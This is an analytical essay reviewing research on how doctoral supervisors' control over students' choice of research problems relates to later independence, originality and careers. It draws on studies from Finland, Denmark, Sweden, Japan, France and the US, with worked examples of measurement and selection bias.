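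### Whether supervisors describe the same supervision

Students' reports would be easier to trust if supervisors gave similar ones. In *Doctoral supervisors' and supervisees' perceptions on supervisory support and frequency of supervision*, Anttila, Pyhältö and Tikkanen (2023) surveyed 768 doctoral candidates and 561 supervisors at a large Finnish university. They asked candidates for an example of good supervision they had experienced and supervisors what good supervision is, then sorted the answers into four kinds of support.

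| Kind of support | Candidates | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Informational (advice, feedback, regular meetings) | 71% | 59% |
| Emotional (encouragement, trust, care) | 22% | 32% |
| Instrumental (funding, facilities, references) | 5% | 3% |
| Co-constructional (creating ideas together) | 2% | 6% |

Supervisors and candidates mostly agreed that advice comes first, but they differed more over the student's own part in the work. Supervisors stressed the candidate's responsibility, and one described the job as guiding students to find solutions themselves without "giving ready solutions or commanding". Candidates were more concerned with whether the supervisor had time for them and answered emails. Sessions spent developing ideas together were the rarest in the candidates' examples, but those who mentioned them found them very engaging. These sessions may be the most useful for someone trying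 to learn how a mentor thinks up and rejects problems.

Supervisors and candidates also gave different accounts of how often they met. Among supervisors, 43% said they supervised each candidate weekly, but only 26% of candidates said they received weekly supervision. Supervision less than once every six months was reported by 7% of candidates and 1% of supervisors. Anttila and colleagues suggest that supervisors may count seminars and group meetings that students don't think of as supervision.

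The difference between supervisors' and students' answers is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Anttila and colleagues protected anonymity by not matching supervisors with their own students, and only about one in six people in each group replied. If attentive supervisors were more likely to reply, the two groups' answers could differ even if every answer was accurate. Burow's sample of ten Copenhagen pairs is far smaller, but it is better evidence on this point because she compared two descriptions of the same relationship.

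Recordings avoid some of these problems. In unfinished research that Wichmann-Hansen described in 2024, supervisors did 78% of the talking in 81 videos of individual meetings, most of them with doctoral students. A supervisor could talk that much while explaining their reasoning in useful detail, so the figure doesn't measure control. But it suggests that students had little room to make their own arguments.

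Candidates who received supervision at least monthly were more satisfied than the rest (5.8 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). They also expected to finish in about 4.9 years, compared with 7.2, and were less likely to have considered dropping out. This seems to support Wichmann-Hansen and Nielsen's concern about hands-off supervision. However, full-time candidates met their supervisors more often than part-time ones, and they would expect to finish sooner anyway. Meeting frequency also doesn't show who makes the decisions.

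### Who thinks of the problem

The Aarhus questions about choices and direction don't cover who came up with the research problem, but interviews come closer to doing so. In *The stifling silence around scholarly creativity in doctoral education*, Brodin (2017) interviewed 14 doctoral students and their 14 supervisors in four disciplines in Sweden. Swedish regulations require doctoral students to show that they can formulate research questions creatively. Brodin's earlier studies had suggested that departments didn't always encourage this, and she wanted to know why.

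The clearest cases of assigned problems were in psychiatry, where two of the three students were working on their supervisors' ideas. One of them saw the thesis mainly as a job. The other's supervisor said that a student who only takes the results has gone through half of the creative process, because the other half is finding the question and designing the experiment. The third student had chosen both the research problem and the methods, and was the only one of the three who felt a clear demand to be creative.

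The psychiatry supervisors disagreed about whether this was a problem. One thought that students should learn the craft of doing experiments first and become independent later, as postdoctoral researchers. This is a form of scaffolding in which the mentor steps back only after the doctorate. Another complained that the medical faculty had become afraid of anything unusual, which was especially hard on students who arrived with their own topic. A third blamed the admission system. Supervisors now have to outline a project to get funding and then advertise for a student to do it, which settles much of the project before the student applies.

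Students who weren't tied to a supervisor's project weren't always free to be original, though. In philosophy, where outside funding was less common, students felt they had to be creative but only "within very firm frames". One described seminars in which critics attacked an entire idea as wrong from the start, and several people knew of students who had collapsed after presenting their work. A philosophy supervisor thought students needed time to learn from their own mistakes without too much steering, and worried that a four-year degree assumes their attempts will succeed.

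In educational research, the difficulty was that hardly anyone asked for creativity. One supervisor had never heard of anyone even questioning a dissertation for lacking it. The musicians had the most creative freedom, partly because artistic research didn't yet have settled traditions to follow.

Brodin's interviews show that control over doctoral students can come from funders, examiners and the customs of a discipline as well as from supervisors. They are poor evidence that assigned problems make students less creative, because three pairs in psychiatry are too few to show this and Brodin didn't compare the originality of the finished theses. Her method was also designed to uncover power relationships, so she was likely to find some. She acknowledges that students who are assigned problems may instead be taking part in a group's collective creativity and learning which contributions the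 discipline will recognise.

Supervisors have reason to avoid risky problems because a student has only a few years to produce a thesis. The sociologists Sara Delamont and Paul Atkinson, whose studies of how science students learn research include *Doctoring Uncertainty* (2001), described supervisors giving students problems that were likely to work. Pressure to finish quickly seems to make supervisors more cautious. Wichmann-Hansen cites a survey of 254 master's thesis supervisors at Aarhus, conducted after a Danish reform intended to speed up students' progress. In that survey, 56% said they now advised students against risky projects more than before.

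A safe problem may well be right for a first project, and a doctorate rarely requires more. Brodin cites focus groups in which 276 American academics said that most dissertations were very good but made only "a modest contribution to the field", and that outstanding ones were extremely rare. But choosing a problem includes judging whether it is likely to work, and a student doesn't get to practise that if her supervisor gives her a safe problem without explaining the choice.

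### What students can't report

Because the Aarhus students rated their supervision and their own independence in the same questionnaire, the regressions can't rule out reverse causation. Supervisors may take over more decisions when a student is struggling, so control could correlate with low independence even if it did no harm. Capable students who ask good questions will probably get more specific tips, which could make advising look more helpful than it is.

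Supervisors seem to adapt to their students. In *PhD student-supervisor relationship and its impacts* (2025), an interview study with 50 students and 11 supervisors in Hong Kong, some supervisors said that their relationships with students had made them reflect on their coaching style and had affected how they selected later students. Both effects are reasons to doubt that supervision styles are distributed randomly among students.

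The stage of the degree could produce a similar pattern. Aarhus University tells supervisors that independence grows through the PhD. If supervisors also make fewer decisions as the thesis takes shape, a sample that mixes beginners with people about to graduate will show a correlation between less control and more independence. Researchers can adjust for year of study, but students in the same year can be at very different points in their projects.

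As with Mainhard's questionnaire, students who like their supervisor may rate everything higher, which would make advising look more effective than it is. This bias can't easily explain why controlling went with higher satisfaction but lower independence. The distinction between advising and controlling is therefore more convincing than the estimates of how much either helps.

Better questionnaires, such as ones given to the same students every year, could fix some of this, but they still wouldn't show whether a student judges research problems well. Torben K. Jensen, one of the researchers behind the Aarhus survey, said in Omnibus' *Research is a handicraft* that a PhD should train research judgement, including the ability to assess "what constitutes a good project". In 2021, 91% of the Aarhus students said they had received at least some guidance on posing research questions that contribute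 to their field, but no one assessed the questions they posed as part of the survey.

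## Supervision style and later careers in Japanese life-science laboratories

The Aarhus students rated their independence while they still had supervisors, so their answers can't show what happened to them afterwards. In studies of life scientists in Japan, Sotaro Shibayama, who researches the training of scientists, and several colleagues recorded how much freedom the scientists had as doctoral students, then traced their publications and promotions for years.

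### How a laboratory divides the work

Japanese universities traditionally organised research around "chairs", laboratories each led by a full professor who has strong authority over how younger staff and students train (Wang and Shibayama, 2022, *Mentorship and creativity*). Students often join as undergraduates and stay with the same professor until they finish the PhD.

Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013), in *Adaptating Organization in Science*, surveyed 396 heads of Japanese biology laboratories. They asked who chose the subject, formed the hypothesis, planned the experiments, carried them out, analysed the data and wrote the papers. Heads did most of the planning, and the other members did most of the experiments. In about 60% of laboratories, neither junior researchers nor PhD students took a leading role in planning. In about 20%, junior researchers did but PhD students did not, and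 in another 20%, both did.

This division is practical because choosing a subject requires knowing what competitors are doing, including in unpublished work, and newcomers rarely know this. Experiments on living cells or animals also need daily attention, which professors can rarely give. But a student who only runs experiments gets little practice in choosing problems. One interviewee complained that laboratories commonly exploited students "as if they were technicians", and that some tracked attendance like a factory. Another interviewee let lab members pursue topics that seemed likely to fail, because the work was too laborious to get through without strong motivation.

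Laboratories whose members did more of the planning had more citations per staff member, but the benefit seemed to come mainly from planning by junior researchers. Where they already led the planning, letting PhD students lead too added nothing overall, and in basic research it seemed to do some harm. One laboratory head recalled a PhD student who was obsessed with an unpromising idea and gave it up only when later papers proved it wrong. In applied research, the laboratories where both groups led did best. Shibayama and colleagues suggest that people may learn to plan applied research sooner than basic research.

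Heads who involved members in planning also tended to monitor their PhD students more often. This resembles the scaffolding style in the Aarhus research.

### Autonomy and exploration

The output of a whole laboratory doesn't show how its students turn out. Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and 791 of their PhD students, and separated two aspects of training, autonomy and exploration. Exploration is how far a student's work moves away from what the professor already knows.

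Wang and Shibayama studied the same two aspects in a similar sample of 143 professors and 685 students. To measure autonomy, they asked professors to rate their students' role in choosing the topic, forming the hypothesis, planning experiments, analysing data and writing papers. Each rating was 0 for no role, 0.5 for a supporting role or 1 for the main role, and the autonomy score was the average of the five ratings.

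Two students can have the same average even if only one of them chose her topic. Suppose one student has no part in choosing the topic, helps the professor with the hypothesis and planning, and takes the main role in analysis and writing. She scores 0.6, close to the sample's average of 0.62. A student who chooses her own topic and hypothesis, helps with planning and analysis, and leaves the writing to the professor also scores 0.6. Wang and Shibayama also tested the five tasks separately, and the results were largely consistent.

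They measured exploration by comparing the references in the professor's papers from before the student started with the references in the student's own papers during the PhD.

exploration = 1 − (references in both sets ÷ references in the smaller set)

If the professor cited 2,000 works and the student cited 100, with 15 in common, the score would be 1 − 15/100 = 0.85. A score of 0 means that one set contains all of the other, and a score of 1 means that the sets share no works.

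Autonomy and exploration were almost uncorrelated in this sample (0.006), so describing both as "freedom" would be misleading. A professor can assign a topic far from the laboratory's usual work, and a student who is free to choose can pick one central to it.

The autonomy score is limited because each professor gave one set of answers for all their students. When the researchers later surveyed 160 of the former students, the students' answers correlated only weakly with the professors' on who set the topic (0.17) and who did the writing (0.14), and not significantly on hypotheses or planning. Burow's Copenhagen pairs disagreed in much the same way.

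### The early cost and the later gain

Shibayama found that PhD students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term and better in the long term. This is because a laboratory works most efficiently when an experienced professor plans the experiments and the students carry them out. A student who does her own planning loses some of that efficiency, but she practises what she will have to do when she runs a laboratory.

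This pattern is harder to explain by selection than a simple advantage would be. If professors had simply given better students more autonomy, those students should have performed better from the start. Personality could still explain it, since people who insist on pursuing their own ideas might start slowly and do well later under any professor.

In Wang and Shibayama's sample, students with more autonomy also published fewer papers during the PhD and slightly more once they had become faculty members, but neither link was statistically significant. A professor therefore has some reason to expect that autonomy will reduce a student's output early and increase it later, but can't be confident that either effect is large.

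### The professor's conflict of interest

If the trade-off is real, a professor who cares only about their own output has a reason to make a student's decisions for her, even if she would be better off making them herself. The professor is usually an author on the laboratory's papers, so they also lose output when the student learns by making her own mistakes. By the time this practice improves her work, she has normally left, and her later papers add more to her reputation than to the professor's.

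Former students can make up for the effort a professor spent training them by contributing labour or by improving the professor's reputation through their own success. But Shibayama found that this typically happens when their training involved little exploration, probably because a former student who still works on the professor's subjects is more useful to the laboratory, and other people are more likely to credit the professor for the student's work. The narrower training made students' research less original.

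An example shows how the incentives work. Suppose a student whose professor makes the decisions publishes four papers during the PhD and ten afterwards, while a student with autonomy publishes three during the PhD and fourteen afterwards. The professor values each later paper at 0.3 of one of the professor's own if the student stays close to the professor's subjects, and at 0.1 if the student moves far from them.

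| Training | Papers during the PhD | Later papers | Value to the professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor decides, close topic | 4 | 10 | 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Student decides, close topic | 3 | 14 | 3 + 0.3 × 14 = 7.2 |
| Student decides, distant topic | 3 | 14 | 3 + 0.1 × 14 = 4.4 |

Autonomy gives the student three more papers over her career wherever she works, but the professor gains only if she stays close to the laboratory's subjects. With autonomy, the professor loses one early paper and the student writes four extra ones later, so the professor benefits only if each later paper is worth more to them than a quarter of one of their own. The professor in this example would give students plenty of autonomy but discourage them from leaving the laboratory's subjects.

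Each professor may be acting reasonably, but if all of them do the same, the field's research becomes less varied. Shibayama describes this as a second conflict, between individual scientists and the scientific community. As one remedy, Wang and Shibayama suggest funding PhD students through independent fellowships rather than grants that professors use to hire them.

Professors have other motives too, and some accept a loss because they think teaching is part of the job. The interviewee who complained that laboratories exploited students also told Shibayama and colleagues that universities should respect students more than professors.

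### Organisational and cognitive independence

A scientist can publish many papers on someone else's research agenda without becoming independent. In *Early career training and development of academic independence*, Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021) distinguished two ways scientists become independent.

Organisational independence is freedom from control within an institution, which scientists gain as they rise to higher positions. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama measured it by whether a person was an assistant, associate or full professor. Cognitive independence is having one's own research agenda instead of following other people's. They measured it by whether the person had published at least one novel paper in the last five years.

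A 2018 survey covered life scientists who had earned their PhDs in Japan between 1995 and 2011. The analysis included the 188 who held faculty positions at the time of the survey and had supervised their own students. Respondents recalled how much responsibility they had for each stage of research during their PhD. They also described their laboratory's research at the time, including whether its topics were traditional or up to date, its methods orthodox or unorthodox, and its approach limited to one discipline or spread across several.

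People who had major responsibility for choosing the subject, forming the hypothesis and writing the papers were 37% more likely to become associate professors, and about 8% more likely to become full professors, than people who had none. Responsibility for planning and running experiments made no clear difference. People who had worked on unconventional topics were 67% more likely to publish novel papers later.

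Autonomy didn't clearly predict novel work, nor did unconventional topics clearly predict promotion. A student who wants to run her own group and do original work may therefore need both autonomy and an unconventional topic. The PhD years seemed to matter more than the postdoctoral years when the researchers included both in the same analysis.

However, someone whose professor assigned her an unconventional topic would give the same answers as someone who had chosen it. The result is therefore evidence for working on unconventional topics, whoever picks them, but it doesn't show that choosing a topic makes students more original.

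Promotion is also a rough measure of independence, since an assistant professor may have a more distinctive research agenda than a full professor who has spent years on a former mentor's. The link between autonomy and rank is better evidence that autonomy helps people advance in a university than that it teaches them to think for themselves.

### How the researchers computed novelty

The measure of novelty is based on the idea that new research often combines existing knowledge in new ways. A paper counts as novel if it cites at least one pair of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. About 10% of papers meet this test.

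Wang and Shibayama report that earlier work found such papers more likely to become highly cited, but also more variable in their success. Other scientists tend to recognise them late, and their influence is often greatest outside their own field. The measure therefore seems to capture something about risky research. But it can't distinguish an important new combination from a pointless one, and it would give no credit to a biologist who asked an excellent new question using only familiar literature.

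Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama's version also favours people who publish a lot, because one novel paper is enough to count as cognitively independent. If every paper had an independent 10% chance of being novel, a scientist with five papers in five years would have a 41% chance of qualifying, and one with twenty would have an 88% chance, even if the second scientist's research agenda were no more original than the first's.

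Another limitation is that students who train across several disciplines will later cite an unusual mix of journals. This could account for part of the link between unconventional training and novel papers, even if the training did not improve their ability to find good problems.

### When a mentor's originality passes on

Wang and Shibayama asked whether students of more original professors became more original themselves, and whether autonomy helped or hindered this. They measured originality by the share of a person's papers that were novel, so publishing more did not in itself raise the score.

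Either close or hands-off supervision could plausibly train a student better. If much of scientific skill is tacit, as Polanyi thought, a student might learn more by watching her professor make every decision. But a professor who leaves the decisions to her has to teach her how to make them, which may be more useful when she later works on something else.

During the PhD, the professor's originality had no clear effect on the average student's. Once the students had become faculty members, those with more original professors produced more novel work, but only if they had had plenty of autonomy as students. If one professor's share of novel papers was ten percentage points higher than another's, the estimates imply that their former students' shares would differ by about eight points if the students had had full autonomy (a score of 1), and hardly at all if they had had very little (a score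 of 0.2). Exploration had a similar effect, in that professors' originality passed on only to students who had worked well away from their professors' own subjects.

By the same estimates, students given more autonomy later did more novel work only if their professor's own share of novel papers was above about 15%. The average share was around 10%. Under professors below the 15% level, students with more autonomy later did less novel work. Autonomy therefore doesn't seem to produce originality by itself, and a student with a lot of it under an unoriginal professor may be no better off.

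This evidence is suggestive but not firm. When Wang and Shibayama used former students' ratings of autonomy instead of the professors', the long-term result was no longer statistically significant, although that sample was much smaller.

They argue that training explains the delayed effect better than selection does. If original students had picked original professors, the resemblance should have shown up during the PhD. In a separate survey, 86% of students said they had chosen their laboratory for its research area and only 23% for its research performance, and most had joined before they had any research record. These arguments are reasonable, but selection could also produce a delay. An original student might spend the PhD on the laboratory's projects and show her originality only after she leaves.

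### Time on the first topic

Students differ in who chooses their first topic and how long they stay with it. In *Shaping scientific careers*, Mattsson and Shibayama (2025) asked 270 mid-career life scientists how they had divided their time between topics during their PhD and postdoctoral training, then traced their publications for 15 years after the PhD.

Novelty rose and then fell with the time scientists had spent on their first topic, a pattern called an inverted U. Mattsson and Shibayama suggest that scientists benefit at first from learning a topic well, but learn less with each extra year and eventually get stuck in familiar ways of thinking. Those who had stayed too long were less likely to make novel discoveries even after they changed topics. Other researchers have found a separate inverted U for how far students move from their mentor's subjects.

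Spending more time on preparation, which includes finding and formulating the research question, was also associated with more novel work, while spending more time producing results was associated with less novel work. Both links lasted for over ten years after people had moved on to other topics.

This is some of the closest evidence that students learn to choose problems by practising. A student who receives a finished plan skips most of the preparation, which may be the part of the project that would help her most with later ones. It is also a reason not to judge a slow start too harshly, because a few months of searching for a question can look like a lack of progress.

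But Mattsson and Shibayama measured how long people spent on preparation, not whether their professors had left them to do it. Someone could spend months developing a question in weekly meetings with a directive supervisor. Curious people may also enjoy exploring questions and go on to write unusual papers however they were trained. The 270 scientists are probably the same ones who answered the 2018 survey, so this result is not separate evidence for the findings on independence.

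### Supervisors repeat their own training

Professors often seem to supervise the way their own professors did. In Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama's survey, supervisors who had major responsibility for choosing their own PhD subject were 27% more likely to give their student the same responsibility than supervisors who had none. They found a similar pattern for forming hypotheses, but not for planning experiments or writing papers. The results were much the same when they left out people who had stayed in one laboratory since their PhD.

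Differences between scientific fields accounted for only 6% of the variation in who set the subject, and most of that came from medicine. Within the life sciences, a student's freedom therefore seems to depend much more on her professor than on the customs of her field. Professors may simply supervise the way they were supervised, without ever having weighed the costs and benefits of giving students freedom. If so, a controlling professor could also affect the students of their former students.

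### Able students, missing students and memory

The main rival explanation for the results on independence is that professors gave more responsibility to students who were already more able. One scientist whom Shibayama and colleagues interviewed made a similar argument about universities, saying that students at top universities could advance their research on their own, while those at lower-ranked ones would be at a loss if they had autonomy, so lab heads there had to treat them more like technicians.

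Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama tried to account for ability by adjusting for how much students had published before the PhD. The link between responsibility and rank remained. But few have published much by then, and a professor who has worked with a student for two years will know things about her that a publication count doesn't show.

Their sample also left out everyone who had quit academia, which could make autonomy look better than it is. Suppose 100 students choose their own subjects and another 100 are assigned theirs, and 15 in each group eventually become associate professors. If the students who choose their subjects quit academia more often, perhaps only 30 of them are still there to answer the survey, compared with 50 of the others. Half of the respondents who chose their subjects would then be associate professors, against 30% of the others, even though both groups started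 with the same chance.

Respondents may also have misremembered their training, which had ended between seven and 23 years earlier. A successful professor may remember a joint decision as her own, which would create an apparent link between autonomy and success where none existed. Respondents also credited themselves with more responsibility as students than they gave their own students, a difference that Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama attribute to bias. Asking professors about their current students avoids relying on distant memories, but professors don't see everything about their students' training.

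In an international survey that Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama cite, 60% of Japanese respondents had chosen their own PhD topic, close to the 65% across all the countries surveyed. The figure was 64% in the UK and 85% in the US. But Japanese PhD students often fund their own studies, and few work as hired assistants on a professor's grant. A supervisor elsewhere who has promised a funder particular results may not be able to offer the same freedom. A professor may also have more influence on students who spend several years with them than on students who can easily work with other people.

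A related study in Sweden, *Risk in science* (Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, 2026), found that life-science PhD students tended to take about as much risk in their research as their supervisors did. The link lasted for ten years, even after students had left the university and changed topics, and differences between supervisors accounted for about a quarter of the variation between students. Among students who changed supervisors partway through, the longer the original supervisor had stayed, the more closely the student's risk-taking matched theirs and the less it matched the replacement's. Selection can't easily explain this pattern, although supervisors don't leave at random.

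The Swedish researchers studied attitudes to risk rather than how much supervisors decided for their students. But the link between supervisors' and students' attitudes was stronger when supervisors mentored more often, so a supervisor who rarely sees a student may pass on less of their attitude to risk, whether good or bad.

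## Topic overlap with the supervisor, first jobs and first grants

The researchers in Japan had to ask scientists how much freedom they had been given, which limited most of their samples to a few hundred people. Topic overlap (how similar a student's research subjects are to her supervisor's) is easier to measure because the student's thesis and the supervisor's papers are on record. Researchers can compare these texts for tens of thousands of students.

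Topic overlap does not measure supervision style, because a student may freely choose her supervisor's topic, or her supervisor may assign her a distant one. In the Japanese laboratories, autonomy and exploration were almost unrelated. Studies of overlap can therefore show what happens to students who stay close to a mentor's topics or move away from them, but not who made that decision.

### How a program compares two texts

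The program first turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each number is a count of how often one word appears. Suppose a thesis contains "tube" three times, "pressure" four times and "coral" not at all, which gives the vector (3, 4, 0). A paper by the supervisor gives (4, 3, 0). Cosine similarity compares the two:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) ÷ (length of one vector × length of the other)

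The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for both vectors. Their similarity is (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) ÷ 25 = 0.96. A thesis with the vector (0, 3, 4), which is more about coral than tubes, would score 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 against the same paper. A long text doesn't score higher just for being long, because doubling every count also doubles the length of the vector.

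Simple counts treat "coral" and "reef" as unrelated words. Newer programs use a neural network that learns which words appear in similar contexts and gives those words similar vectors. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, used this method on French doctoral theses. They turned each thesis abstract into 100 numbers and compared it with the abstract of every paper the supervisor had published from three years before the thesis defence to one year after. They kept only the highest similarity:

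topic distance = 1 − highest similarity

Patsali and colleagues call this score "independence", although it doesn't measure who set the student's agenda. Because they use the highest similarity, a student counts as close to her supervisor if she matches any one of the supervisor's lines of research. A supervisor with 50 papers is more likely than one with five to have a paper close to the student's work by chance, so they adjusted for the number of papers.

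Patsali and colleagues give the example of a professor with two students. One wrote a thesis on the marine organisms that grow on offshore structures, and the professor's most similar paper was about inflatable tubes. The similarity was 0.848, so the distance was 0.152, far above average. The other student wrote about the buckling of pressurised tubes and had a distance of only 0.058. But an earlier working paper, *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, adds that the first student had a co-supervisor whose research was much closer to the thesis. A student can therefore look very independent of one mentor while working on another's subject. The main results were similar when Patsali and colleagues also counted co-supervisors' papers.

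Raw scores from different programs aren't comparable. In the French data, no similarity was below 0.7, and a score around 0.7 meant the two texts came from different disciplines. *Reproduction of Scientists* (Woo and Shibayama, 2026) used another program on US dissertations and found an average similarity of about 0.3. Researchers therefore often report results in standard deviations, which measure how far scores in a sample typically lie from its average.

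### French students after the PhD

Patsali and colleagues had records of all science, technology, engineering and mathematics theses defended in France between 2004 and 2013. They could measure topic distance for 42,630 of them, about half. They counted graduates as having started an academic career if they published at least one paper from an academic institution between two and six years after their defence. The table shows how outcomes differed when topic distance was one standard deviation greater, after adjusting for characteristics of the student, supervisor and thesis.

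| Outcome | Average | Difference with greater distance |
|---|---|---|
| Started an academic career | 49% | +1 percentage point |
| *Only those who started one:* | | |
| Papers in five years | 5.68 | +0.13 |
| Yearly citations per paper | 3.26 | −0.26 |
| Worked outside France | 46% | −1.3 percentage points |
| Worked in the US | 11% | −1.3 percentage points |
| Number of co-authors | 27 | No clear difference |

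Students who moved away from their supervisors' subjects were slightly more likely to stay in academia, but those who stayed there had fewer citations per paper and were less likely to work abroad.

In the working paper, which covered 46,774 theses from 1995 to 2013, one standard deviation more similarity was associated with a 2.1-point lower chance of an academic career. Among graduates who had an academic career, more similarity was also associated with more co-authors. In the published version, the career effect is about half as large and the link to co-authors has disappeared. For that version, Patsali and colleagues also moved the start of their publication count a year later, so that papers from the PhD would not be mistaken for evidence of a later career. This may explain part of the difference.

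The quarter of students whose thesis topics were closest to their supervisors' work were over three percentage points less likely to start an academic career than students in the other quarters, who did not differ significantly from one another. This suggests that writing a thesis very close to a supervisor's work may reduce a student's chances of an academic career, but that moving as far away as possible helps little more than moving a moderate distance. The gap of over three points is small compared with the 31-point difference between students who published at least one paper during the PhD and those who published none.

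Patsali and colleagues suggest that hiring committees look for evidence that a candidate can run her own research, and that a thesis far from the supervisor's subjects provides it. But a student who stays close benefits from the supervisor's reputation, which brings her contacts abroad and attention for her papers. This is plausible, but they had no data on why committees hired anyone. They also count temporary postdoctoral researchers and permanent professors equally as having academic careers.

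The averages combine opposite results from different fields. Among those who stayed in academia, greater topic distance from the supervisor was associated with worse career outcomes in engineering and in the combined group of medicine, biology and chemistry, but with better outcomes in mathematics and physics.

Woo and Shibayama's results for the United States are less favourable to working on topics far from the mentor's. They studied 78,102 students of 17,010 mentors, and treated a scientist's career as over when she stopped publishing. On average, students whose mentors allowed more distant topics had slightly shorter careers and published fewer papers, but covered a broader range of topics. The results were similar when they instead used the distance between each student's own topics and her mentor's.

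Distance from the mentor's topic went with longer careers in fast-moving fields and shorter ones in slow-moving fields. Woo and Shibayama suggest that students who explore may be better placed for jobs in new areas, whereas students in settled fields may need their mentor's prestige. Distance also harmed careers more when the mentor had trained few people. In a large group, students who stay close to the mentor's topic may compete with each other for the same jobs.

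### Why looking only at those who stay can reverse a result

The French results on citations cover only the graduates who stayed in academia. If topic distance affects who stays, comparing graduates with close and distant topics can be misleading, because the two groups who remain may differ even if the original groups of students were identical.

In this invented example, 100 students write theses close to their supervisors' work and 100 write distant ones. Each group has 40 strong students, all of whom stay in academia. Hiring committees prefer distant topics, so they also hire 40 of the remaining 60 students with distant topics but only 10 of the remaining 60 with close ones. A distant topic raises every student's yearly citations per paper by 0.5.

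| | Close topic | Distant topic |
|---|---|---|
| Strong students who stay | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Their citations per paper | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Other students who stay | 10 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Their citations per paper | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average for everyone who stays | (40×5.0 + 10×2.0) ÷ 50 = 4.4 | (40×5.5 + 40×2.5) ÷ 80 = 4.0 |

Distant topics increase citations by 0.5, but a researcher who looked only at the people who stayed would conclude that they reduce citations by 0.4. Students with distant topics have a lower average in this group only because more of the weaker ones stayed.

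The French students whose subjects were further from their supervisors' were also more likely to stay in academia, but those who stayed were cited less. The published figures give a rough idea of how much of the drop in citations could come from selection. Suppose 100 students each move one standard deviation further from their supervisors' subjects, so that 50 of them stay in academia instead of 49. If the move doesn't change how often the original 49 are cited, they still average 3.26 citations. Even if nobody cites the extra person, the overall average falls only to 49 × 3.26 ÷ 50 = 3.19, a drop of about 0.07, whereas Patsali and colleagues found a drop of 0.26.

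Adding a few weaker researchers could therefore turn a very small benefit into an apparent loss, but it would explain only about a quarter of the French result. The rest may be real harm from leaving the supervisor's subject. It could also be a larger selection effect, if distance helps some people stay and causes others to leave, or if students who choose distant topics already differed from the others.

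A student choosing a thesis topic doesn't yet know whether she will stay in academia, so both findings matter to her. Multiplying the French averages gives a rough estimate per PhD graduate, counting those who leave as publishing nothing. One standard deviation more distance would go with about 4% more papers (0.50 × 5.81 compared with 0.49 × 5.68) but about 4% fewer total yearly citations. Whether distance looks good for her therefore depends on what she wants from a career.

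### First grants in US biomedicine

Ding, Liu and colleagues report a larger benefit from staying close to an advisor's research topics in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* (*Organization Science*). They studied the first ten years of running a laboratory for 11,289 biomedical scientists who had trained under 5,632 advisors at US universities between 1985 and 2009.

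Scientists whose research overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win an R01, the US National Institutes of Health's standard grant for an independent research project. They also won more R01s and more money, published more papers, and had more citations and more highly cited papers. The evidence is strongest for grants. Ding and colleagues described the evidence on scientific impact as weak in an earlier version of the study, which included 15,271 scientists.

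Ding and colleagues considered how working on her advisor's subject could help or hurt a scientist. She can use more of the tacit knowledge she picked up in training, and she may benefit from her advisor's status if reviewers trust people they associate with a famous laboratory. But reviewers may also doubt that she is independent, and she may have to compete with her advisor for the same grants. Because overlap was associated with better results overall, they concluded that the advantages probably outweighed the disadvantages.

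Ding and colleagues tested whether overlap helped mainly by passing on tacit knowledge or through the advisor's status. If status is the main benefit, overlap should help more when the advisor is more eminent. The earlier version describes two tests of this prediction. One compared "academic siblings", scientists who had trained under the same advisor. The other used the timing of major scientific awards, because an award suddenly raises an advisor's status but doesn't change what a former student learned from them years before. In both tests, the benefit of overlap shrank as the advisor's status rose. The published study also compared fields of different maturity, and Ding and colleagues concluded from all the tests together that tacit knowledge mattered more than status.

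These tests are good evidence against the simplest version of the status explanation, which Patsali and colleagues used for the French citations, but they don't measure tacit knowledge directly. A more famous advisor may also be a stronger competitor or get more of the credit for a former student's work, and either could hide a real benefit from status. The grants also have a more ordinary explanation. A new professor who stays on the subject she trained in has years of relevant results to put in her applications, and reviewers may reward her for that even if her advisor taught her nothing she couldn't have read.

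The results also apply only to people who already ran laboratories. If scientists whose topics were close to their supervisors' had to be better in other ways to reach that position, those strengths may explain some of their later success. A doctoral student can't conclude from this study that staying close to her supervisor's topic would improve her chances of running a laboratory.

### Disruptiveness

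If scientists stay close to their advisors' subjects, they might win grants for safe extensions of old work. Ding and colleagues checked for this by measuring disruptiveness, which is how far later researchers cite a paper in place of the work it built on. The usual measure, which Funk and Owen-Smith developed for patents, sorts later papers into three groups:

disruptiveness = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

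A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. If A is 30, B is 10 and C is 60, the score is (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.2. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite both.

Ding and colleagues found no link between topic overlap with the advisor and disruptiveness in scientists' early work. This is some reassurance that students don't become less original by staying close to their advisors' topics, but the measure gives even a minor paper a perfect score of 1 if only three later papers cite it and nobody cites any of its references. The finding is compatible with the link found in Japan between unconventional topics and later novelty, since a paper can combine old sources in a new way without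 replacing them.

### Training under two different mentors

Many life scientists train under one mentor for the PhD and another as postdoctoral researchers, so their work can be close to one mentor's and far from the other's. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 scientists, mostly in neuroscience, who had trained under both kinds of mentor. They compared the words in each scientist's abstracts with those in the mentors' abstracts, leaving out papers that the scientist and a mentor had written together. They counted a scientist as having continued in academia if she later trained at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, which about 40% did.

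Compared with scientists who didn't continue, those who did had work more similar to that of both mentors, but their two mentors' work was less alike. Liénard and colleagues concluded that scientists do better if they train under mentors with different expertise and combine it in their own work.

In a statistical model that included all the factors, similarity to the doctoral mentor no longer predicted who continued, but similarity to the postdoctoral mentor and difference between the mentors still did. The mentors' records predicted careers better than topics did. A scientist's odds of continuing were 8.9% higher for each extra person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor had trained.

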